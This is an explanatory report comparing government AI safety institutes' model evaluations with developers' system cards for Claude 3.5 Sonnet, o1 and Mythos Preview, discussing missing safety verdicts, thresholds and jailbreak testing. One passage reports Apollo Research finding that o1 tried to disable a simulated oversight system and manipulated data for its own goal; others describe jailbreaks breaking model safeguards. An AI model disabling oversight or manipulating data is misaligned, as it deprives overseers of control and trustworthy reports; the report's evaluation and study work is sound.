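OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, and the institute published unflattering results in September, so voluntary access had not collapsed. But each developer decides model by model whether to grant access, and Anthropic could withhold a model without breaking a rule or giving a public reason. Relying on these decisions gives an institute some incentive to avoid annoying developers, although the UK institute's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra show little sign of this.

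### The US institute's role in autumn 2026

CAISI's duties barely changed with its latest renaming. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mandate nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still industry's main government contact for testing and still leads unclassified evaluations.

CAISI's part in the newer arrangements is much less clear. In August, the White House kept its voluntary testing framework secret and gave no starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the June order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government.

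The voluntary safety pact that President Trump made with leading AI companies in September relies on what he called "tremendous self-policing". In early November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. In December the White House announced that six of the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. No public account of the pact defines a role for CAISI in checking whether the companies keep their promises.

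CAISI's existing responsibilities are also "not currently codified" in law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so a commerce secretary could rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025.

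## Why the reports give no verdict on whether a model is safe

The institutes' reports describe what models can do and how easily their safeguards fail, but don't declare any model safe. The 2024 joint reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 make this explicit on their first pages. In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few kinds of ability in one version of the model, with methods that were still changing. They would also have needed to study other factors to judge how large and how likely a risk was.

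The disclaimer also says that comparisons between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". The institutes explain that their scaffolds suited some models better than others and that they hadn't adjusted for cost, so customers couldn't use the scores to choose a model. That explanation is narrower than the disclaimer's wording, which, taken literally, would undercut the public summaries, whose main findings are comparisons.

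The UK institute (AISI) was just as careful in its Trends Report a year later. It named no models, said it didn't intend to compare developers, and warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast". In the summary released the same day, AISI said the trends might not continue, but people should take seriously the possibility that they would. The UK government said the report wasn't meant to recommend policies.

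UK AISI's 2026 posts name models but mostly rank them. The institute introduced GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, which leaves open whether OpenAI should have released it.

### What stays unpublished

Until December 2025, the UK institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The UK government says the findings inform its regular dealings with developers, security agencies and other countries, and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The tests can therefore influence a release even though the public reports contain no verdict on whether the model is safe.

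The institutes have kept back several kinds of material:

- the UK institute's biology results from both joint tests
- details of the high-risk tasks behind the Trends Report
- the jailbreaks used on Sonnet, which appear only under labels such as "Known Attack #1"
- most results from the UK institute's studies of novices doing laboratory work
- the UK institute's assessments of models against developers' own risk thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger protections

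The threshold assessments, which measure models against thresholds set by the companies, would come closest to a verdict. The Trends Report mentions that AISI makes these assessments for chemical and biological misuse, but it gives no results, so the public doesn't know how the models did.

The UK institute used the same wording about the missing biology results for both Sonnet and o1, so the omission looks more like a policy on the subject than a reaction to alarming results from either model.

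### Reasons the institutes have given

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave its fullest explanation in October 2024, when it said it considered the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. One problem was elicitation: AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out nearly everything a well-motivated user could get from a model. A model might therefore be certified as safe despite having a dangerous ability that the testers had missed.

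AISI also lacked finished risk models. A risk model traces the path from an ability to a harm, for instance from skill at writing certain code to an attack on critical infrastructure. AISI wrote that without rigorous risk models, it could not turn test results into risk assessments. It had begun to build them, but this is difficult because many abilities have both harmful and harmless uses, and the details often involve highly sensitive information about attackers.

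Secrecy is another stated reason, though it explains the missing details better than the missing verdicts. AISI withheld information about high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It had also said in February 2024 that it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, which a developer might attempt by training a model on the questions. An institute could publish a one-line conclusion without revealing any of this, but outsiders would be unable to check it.

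The UK institute also defined its role to leave the decision to others. It called itself a "secondary check", and it doesn't guarantee that the feedback it gives developers is accurate.

### Likely reasons they haven't given

The institutes may avoid verdicts because they depend on developers for access to models. This is an inference, since neither institute has said so, and the UK institute's critical reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra are evidence against it. Still, a company can more easily accept a critical paper about one kind of behaviour than an official finding that its product is unsafe.

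The practices of NIST, the US institute's parent agency, may also have discouraged verdicts. Both joint reports state that naming a commercial product used in the tests doesn't imply that NIST or the British science department recommends or endorses it. They also state that the comparisons aren't an endorsement of any model. Customers would very likely treat the word "safe" from a national standards agency as an endorsement. These practices can't explain the lack of negative verdicts, since NIST later criticised DeepSeek's models in public.

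Institutes probably also have little to gain from giving a verdict because they lack legal power. A finding of "unsafe" would not stop a release, while a finding of "safe" could embarrass the government after an accident and help the developer deflect blame.

### What a verdict would need

In August 2024 UK AISI announced research on safety cases, which it defined as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. For misuse, such an argument would need a threat model, which describes who might attack what and with which resources. It would also need a capability threshold, evidence of uplift and a judgement of the safeguards. A simple formula, which the institutes don't use, shows how these fit together:

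extra harm = N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who would attempt a given attack, and s is the share of them who would get past the safeguards. Their chance of success is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, so the uplift is p₁ − p₀. H is the harm a successful attack would do. N and H come from the threat model. The threshold is either the amount of extra harm that is acceptable or the level of ability that would lead to that amount.

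Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and 90 of them get past the model's safeguards. If the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.2%, it adds 0.18 successful attacks. If it raises the chance from 1% to 6%, it adds 4.5, or 25 times as many. The safeguards are equally weak in both cases, so testing them alone can't distinguish a minor problem from a serious one.

The Sonnet report has only some of these parts:

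| Part of a verdict | Present? | What the Sonnet report has |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly | A list of nine areas of hacking skill, six of them tested |
| Capability threshold | No | Comparisons with experts and other models |
| Evidence of uplift | No | Three hacking tasks on which testers helped the model |
| Judgement of safeguards | Yes, for the model itself | Jailbreak tests and a conclusion about determined attackers |

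The UK institute listed the hacking skills it provisionally considered relevant to risk, but it didn't test Sonnet on knowledge of critical infrastructure, deceiving people into giving access or writing malicious code. Real attackers often rely on the last two. The institute had found that a model's performance can differ greatly between areas of hacking, so weak results in the six tested areas would not have ruled out useful help in the others. It also acknowledged that it needed to match its harmful requests and jailbreaks more closely to what real attackers do.

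There was no threshold for judging the scores. Sonnet solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, but the report does not indicate whether that was tolerable, or whether 80% would have been. AISI described a full set of thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for release decisions, and noted that 27 countries and the European Union had recognised a role for governments in setting them. It planned to define in advance which test results would cross each threshold. Without such definitions, officials could move a threshold after seeing a score. Fourteen months later, the Trends Report still contained no thresholds set by AISI.

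Evidence of uplift takes the longest to collect. Under the UK institute's plan, automated tests would take a few days, and worrying results would lead to more intensive work. Only the most intensive tier includes uplift studies, and it can take several weeks. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that, without such studies and better tests, the US institute remained "uncertain" how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk.

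The safeguard tests were the most complete, but the institutes still declined to draw conclusions about Sonnet's overall risk because they hadn't assessed defences outside the model, such as bans on malicious users. In the Trends Report, AISI added that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the information it gives could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

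Even a complete estimate of the harm wouldn't settle whether to release a model, because the same ability can also have benefits. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the developers who fix those flaws. Both joint reports state that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on factors outside the model.

### Criticism and replies

*Safety first?* (2024) argued that the UK AI Safety Institute was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published the paper three days before the UK institute's first results, after speaking to dozens of specialists in evaluation and in the regulation of other industries. The paper objected that developers can train models on the test questions, and that small changes after a test can undo safety features. A company could therefore sell the public a different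 version from the one it gave testers.

Its most fundamental objection was that safety isn't a property of a model alone. Drug regulators know what a medicine is for and can weigh its benefits against its side effects. But tests of GPT-4 reveal little about the safety of an app built on it, because that also depends on who uses the app and how.

The think tank also cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the early access it had requested. It wanted laws to make companies share models and training data and to let regulators block releases. It argued that testing isn't meaningful without the power to refuse approval. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that fees on the industry might be necessary.

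Computer Weekly reported this criticism alongside a statement from the UK institute that its work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". The institute also said it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in real use, so it had already conceded much of the criticism. That October it defended the tests on other grounds, arguing that they give an independent check on companies' claims, help developers fix weaknesses and warn governments about new risks.

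The disagreement is about legal powers, since the Ada Lovelace Institute also saw value in testing. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, it later called evaluations "worth investing in" if legislation and enforcement backed them up.

Later events support the think tank's worries about access and versions. OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 without all its planned protections, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute first. But the claim that testing is meaningful only with approval powers is overstated, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's defences after the UK institute broke them, even though no law required it to.

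Legal powers also wouldn't supply the missing evidence. A regulator able to block Sonnet in October 2024 would still have had no threshold or uplift data on which to base a decision. The point about context is strongest for consumer products. It applies less to someone who can use the model directly for help with a cyber attack, so tests of the model itself are more informative in that case.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports another, less persuasive objection, that such tests can't show whether a model is safe because institutes in different countries use different methods. Governments would need common methods to agree on a single pass mark. They don't need them to show that a safeguard fails, which the British and American institutes did for Sonnet using different methods.

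The Center for AI Policy wanted a stronger response to the Sonnet results. It argued that in any other industry, a key product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and it compared the situation to biology experts offering free help to terrorists. But a recall normally depends on a product failing to meet a standard, and the institutes had set none. They also had not shown that the model would give a terrorist much useful help.

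The advocacy group had a stronger argument that the problem was probably worse than the tests showed, because the testers had little time and users would find more ways around the safeguards. The group mainly asked Congress to formally authorise the US institute and let it continue its research, which is a more modest request than the recall comparison suggests.

### Where the institutes came close to a judgement

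It is easier to show that a model has a weakness than to show that it is safe. One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a safeguard that has withstood a hundred attacks may still fail against the next. This helps explain why the institutes' firmest judgements, such as the UK institute's on Sonnet's safeguards, are about weaknesses.

The institute came closest to a risk assessment for hacking when it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone gave it access. Like a threat model, this finding specifies a target and a condition, but it does not specify how many people would attempt such an attack.

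The US institute came closest to a verdict with DeepSeek. NIST reported in a 2025 press release that the models' security flaws and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The hijacking tests reasonably support the warning to developers, but not Lutnick's broader claim about foreign AI, since the evaluation covered three models from one Chinese company. The press release also relied heavily on comparisons between models, less than a year after the joint reports had called such comparisons unreliable. It did not certify the American models as safe, although a reader could easily take their better scores to mean that they are.

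## The institutes' reports beside developers' own system cards

When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, also called a model card, that describes its own tests. In the card, the developer compares the results with its own risk thresholds and announces a decision about release, both of which the institutes avoid doing. Institutes have published their own results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can compare these with the developers' accounts.

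### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), and higher levels require stronger protections. Anthropic concluded in its *Model Card Addendum* that the upgraded Sonnet did not need the protections of the third level, ASL-3.

| | Anthropic's card | Joint institute report |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | General skills, weapons, hacking, autonomy, refusals | Biology, hacking, software, safeguards |
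| Benchmarks | SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld, GPQA and others; unnamed tests of dangerous abilities | LAB-Bench, Cybench, MLAgentBench, HarmBench, AgentHarm, private UK tasks |
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 | Older Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| Human baselines | Success rate on OSWorld, a test of using a computer | Biologists' scores, hackers' solving times, best human machine-learning entries |
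| Safeguards tested | Refusal of toxic prompts; attempts to provoke harmful answers in six languages | Jailbreaks of the model as a chatbot and as an agent |
| Risk rating | ASL-3 protections not required | None |
| Release decision | Released | None |
| Disclosed by one side only | Refusal rates, risks of letting the model control a computer | Scores for hacking and biology, jailbreak success rates |

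Anthropic concluded that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold but published no scores for weapons or hacking. It reported "stronger capabilities across all domains" and improvement on "certain types" of hacking challenge, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was far below the threshold or just under it. The institutes published scores but had no threshold to compare them with.

The card also contains little about safeguards. Anthropic reported that the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the older Sonnet, and wrongly refused 5.3% of harmless ones, down from 11.0%. The card gave no success rates for jailbreaks, so someone who read only the card would not have learned that an attack tuned on the older model still worked on most harmful requests.

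Anthropic's evidence on software is better than the institutes'. The upgraded Sonnet fixed 49.0% of the 500 real faults in open-source programs that make up SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.4% for the older one. With that many tasks, the 15.6-point gap has a standard error of about three points. The UK institute's software tasks had shown a two-point gap with a standard error of about 15. Anthropic chose the benchmark and built the scaffold, which may have suited the new model, but a gap as wide as Anthropic's is hard to explain by scaffolding alone.

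Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 models out of its comparison tables because they spend much longer computing before they answer. That is a fair technical reason, but it also excluded the strongest rival. The US institute included o1-preview and found that it solved one more Cybench task than the upgraded Sonnet.

### o1

OpenAI (2024) rated o1 on a four-step scale of low, medium, high and critical risk. Under its policy, the company could release a model only if the rating was medium or below once safeguards were in place, though it could continue developing a model rated high.

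| | OpenAI's card | Joint institute report |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy, harmful content, deception | Biology, hacking, software |
| Benchmarks | Over 100 hacking challenges, private weapons questions, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench | LAB-Bench, Cybench, MLAgentBench, private UK tasks |
| Comparison models | Almost entirely OpenAI's own | o1-preview, GPT-4o, both Sonnets |
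| Human baselines | Scientists on weapons and laboratory questions, Reddit users on persuasion | Biologists' scores, hackers' solving times, best human machine-learning entries |
| Safeguards tested | Refusals, known jailbreaks, a public jailbreak contest | None |
| Risk rating | Medium overall; medium for weapons and persuasion, low for hacking and autonomy | None |
| Release decision | Released | None |
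| Disclosed by one side only | Tests of safeguards, persuasion and scheming | Comparisons with Anthropic's models, faults in the version tested |

o1 received the highest rating that allowed its release, from a group within the company that wanted to sell it. OpenAI did explain the rating. It found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its definition of medium risk. It judged that o1 could not enable non-experts to do so, because they would lack the necessary laboratory skills. It also gave the model no credit for its safeguards, keeping the same rating with and without them "to err on the side of caution".

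The card contains much more public evidence about biological weapons than the joint report does. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare answers to questions about making biological threats. In 75% of comparisons, they judged answers from a version of o1 without safety training more accurate than a human expert's. In a separate exercise, specialists worked through 34 scenarios for designing new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 as medium risk and 12 as low, and found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

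OpenAI and the US institute both tested o1 on the same 108 biology questions about faulty laboratory procedures, and both found it weaker than human experts. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options and recruited 19 scientists as a new baseline. The median scientist scored 42%, and o1 scored lower. The US institute kept the original format and compared o1 with a different group of biologists. The agreement between the two tests makes this weakness more credible than either result would alone.

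OpenAI's safeguard results are mixed. On a test that scores a model's safety against the most effective tenth of jailbreaks for each prompt, o1 scored 0.72 and GPT-4o 0.22. But in a public contest, 6% of text attacks succeeded against o1, compared with about 3.5% against GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the difference to o1's longer and more detailed answers once an attack had worked. Even at 6%, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

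### Three sets of hacking scores for o1

OpenAI and both institutes tested o1 on capture-the-flag tasks within a few months of one another, and their scores look inconsistent:

| | OpenAI | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 100, from high-school, university and professional contests | 40, from professional-level contests | 47, of which 32 private |
| Attempts per task | 12 | 10 | 10 |
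| Limit per attempt | 60 rounds of tool use | 100 messages, one tool call each | Not stated |
| Version of o1 | Near-final, with safety training | Early, with tool faults | Early, with tool faults |
| Tasks solved | 46% high-school, 13% university, 13% professional | 45% | 79% non-expert, 36% or 46% apprentice |

OpenAI's 46% is for high-school tasks, so its closeness to the US institute's 45% on Cybench is a coincidence. OpenAI's professional tasks are a better comparison with Cybench, and o1 solved 13% of them.

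Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. OpenAI kept only challenges that required some real exploitation, and excluded any that a contestant could solve by copying a textbook example. Cybench includes 11 tasks that the first human team solved in 11 minutes or less, and o1 solved all of them. It solved seven of the other 29, or 24%. Leaving out those 11 tasks removes about two-thirds of the gap.

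However, OpenAI allowed two more attempts per task, which would slightly favor o1 in its test. But its tighter limit on tool use could have kept o1 from solving some tasks, because in the US institute's test the model was still solving new ones late in its allowance.

OpenAI and the US institute also disagreed about whether o1 was better than its predecessor, o1-preview. OpenAI found o1 slightly worse than o1-preview, which solved 50%, 25% and 16% of the three groups of tasks, and attributed this largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. The US institute found o1 ahead by 45% to 35%, after its staff had adapted the scaffold to o1's faults. Those changes might explain the different results, but so might chance. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks were in each group. If each had about 33, o1's 12-point deficit on university tasks would have a standard error of about ten points.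 The lead that the US institute found for o1 was also inconclusive.

The institutes' higher scores don't show that OpenAI was wrong to rate o1's hacking risk as low. OpenAI's criterion was whether the model sufficiently advanced the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities, but OpenAI didn't specify what score would count as sufficient, so it could interpret almost any result in this range as low risk.

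Scores can also differ on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported 49% for the upgraded Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, while the AI Agent Index, an MIT database of AI agents, lists 53% in its entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. On the science test GPQA, Anthropic reported 65.0% on the Diamond subset, and the UK institute measured 60.6% without naming a subset. On OSWorld, the model's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22% when Anthropic allowed it 50 steps instead of 15 and improved the prompt.

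### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it was the company's first card for a model it did not sell. The UK institute (AISI) published a much shorter evaluation that covered only hacking.

| | Anthropic's card | UK institute's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Software, reasoning, computer use, research, hacking and others | Hacking |
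| Benchmarks | Cybench and other public and internal tests | Capture-the-flag tasks, two cyber ranges |
| Comparison models | Opus 4.6, among others | Opus 4.6, among others |
| Human baselines | For hacking, the solving times that come with Cybench | Estimated expert hours for one range |
| Safeguards tested | Describes filters that detect misuse | None |
| Risk rating | Assessed under the Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
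| Release decision | No general release; limited defensive use | None |
| Disclosed by one side only | Reasons for the restriction, plans for filters on later models | Success rates by skill level |

Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model from general release because of its "large increase in capabilities." The Decoder reported that only about 50 companies had access.

According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the card's hacking chapter, Anthropic's filters sort hacking requests by risk but did not block the trusted organisations that had access to Mythos Preview. The card also says that for later models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most requests it classed as high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits.

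Cybench was too easy for Mythos Preview, which solved every task it was given. Anthropic had left out five of the 40 tasks because of limits in its testing equipment, but even if the model had failed all five, it would have solved 87.5% of the tasks, nearly twice o1's share in 2024. kenhuangus quotes Anthropic as saying the model was "saturating nearly all" of its existing tests. AISI's ranges were more informative at that point because they could still measure further progress.

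Neither set of scores predicts the other, because the tasks differed in difficulty and the testers used different settings. AISI also tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic's partners received.

Outside commentators treated the UK evaluation as a check on Anthropic's account. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the evaluation supported the company's claims about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities. AISI had tested that skill only on planted weaknesses.

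AISI can run several companies' models through the same tests, and a developer has less reason to publish a comparison in which its own model does worse. *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, argued that AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems like for like because it had run the same tests since 2023. That overstates how consistent the tests were, since AISI had added harder tasks and changed how it counted attempts.

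### What each document is better for

A system card is the better source for a developer's release decision because it connects test results to a policy, such as OpenAI's rule against releasing models with high risk. Outsiders can later ask whether the company followed that policy. Developers also have more time to test, earlier access to the model, and versions without safety training. Their cards cover subjects that the joint reports left out, such as persuasion and questions about weapons.

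The drawback is that the same company chooses the tests, sets the threshold, runs the evaluation and profits from the release. It can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, by leaving a strong competitor out of a comparison, describing a dangerous ability without giving figures, or treating a poor score as evidence of low ability when a better scaffold might have raised it. OpenAI acknowledged the last problem, writing that its risk tests gave only a "lower bound".

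The joint reports are more useful than system cards for judging how much a score means. US AISI and UK AISI put error bars on their main results and listed the scaffold's faults, the skills they hadn't tested and the limits of their comparisons. Developers sometimes do this too. Anthropic gave 95% ranges for its OSWorld results, although it gave none for SWE-bench Verified in the same card.

A buyer or minister needs both the institute's report and the developer's system card. Findings are most trustworthy where the institute and the developer agree despite their different incentives. For example, both found that o1 was weak on laboratory procedures and that Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models. The hacking result has much greater consequences.

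### Institute findings inside system cards

In 2024, both developers mentioned the institutes' tests in their system cards without giving the results. OpenAI noted that the tests of o1 were "not included in this report".

OpenAI had at least some of the findings by then, because the institutes had shared initial results before the model's release. It gave no reason for leaving them out, but it may have done so because they were preliminary or because the institutes intended to publish their own account.

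The o1 system card did include results from two private testers. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, found that o1 tried to switch off a simulated oversight system in 5% of runs when testers had told it to pursue a goal at all costs. It manipulated data to serve its own goal in 19% of runs. OpenAI was evidently willing to publish unflattering results from outsiders.

The other tester, METR, had tested an earlier version of o1. It judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. The institutes described similar faults in the joint report but didn't publish how often they occurred. If METR's version resembled the one they tested, these faults could have lowered o1's scores on agent tasks considerably. However, the institutes had adapted their scaffolds, so METR's 70% can't be applied directly to their results.

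METR had not yet published its full report when OpenAI released the card, so readers at first had only OpenAI's summary of METR's work and could not check what it had left out. The institutes controlled their own wording by publishing separately, but their summaries came out about two to four weeks after the models. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview appeared within a week of Anthropic's announcement, and until then the developer's account was the only detailed one.

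A developer can also revise a card. In the web version of its o1 card, OpenAI lists which versions of the model it used for each group of tests and says the later one was better at following instructions and formats. The opening sections of the PDF, also dated 5 December 2024, do not contain that list. The list matters because OpenAI ran its risk tests on a near-final version, then judged that the results still applied to the one it released.

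Developers wrote more about outside testing in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and NIST each described their joint work in September 2025, so readers could compare the company's account with the tester's. The Mythos Preview card has a section on external testing. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 summarises METR's findings but includes none from the UK institute, which had not received the model before release.

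The developer therefore influences the record by deciding who tests the model and by editing what appears in the card. An institute can correct a selective summary only if it publishes its own findings. AISI published its findings after breaking GPT-5.5's safeguards, but it has published no such account of its biology tests of Sonnet and o1. If either developer had described those results in a card, the public would have had nothing to compare the description with.
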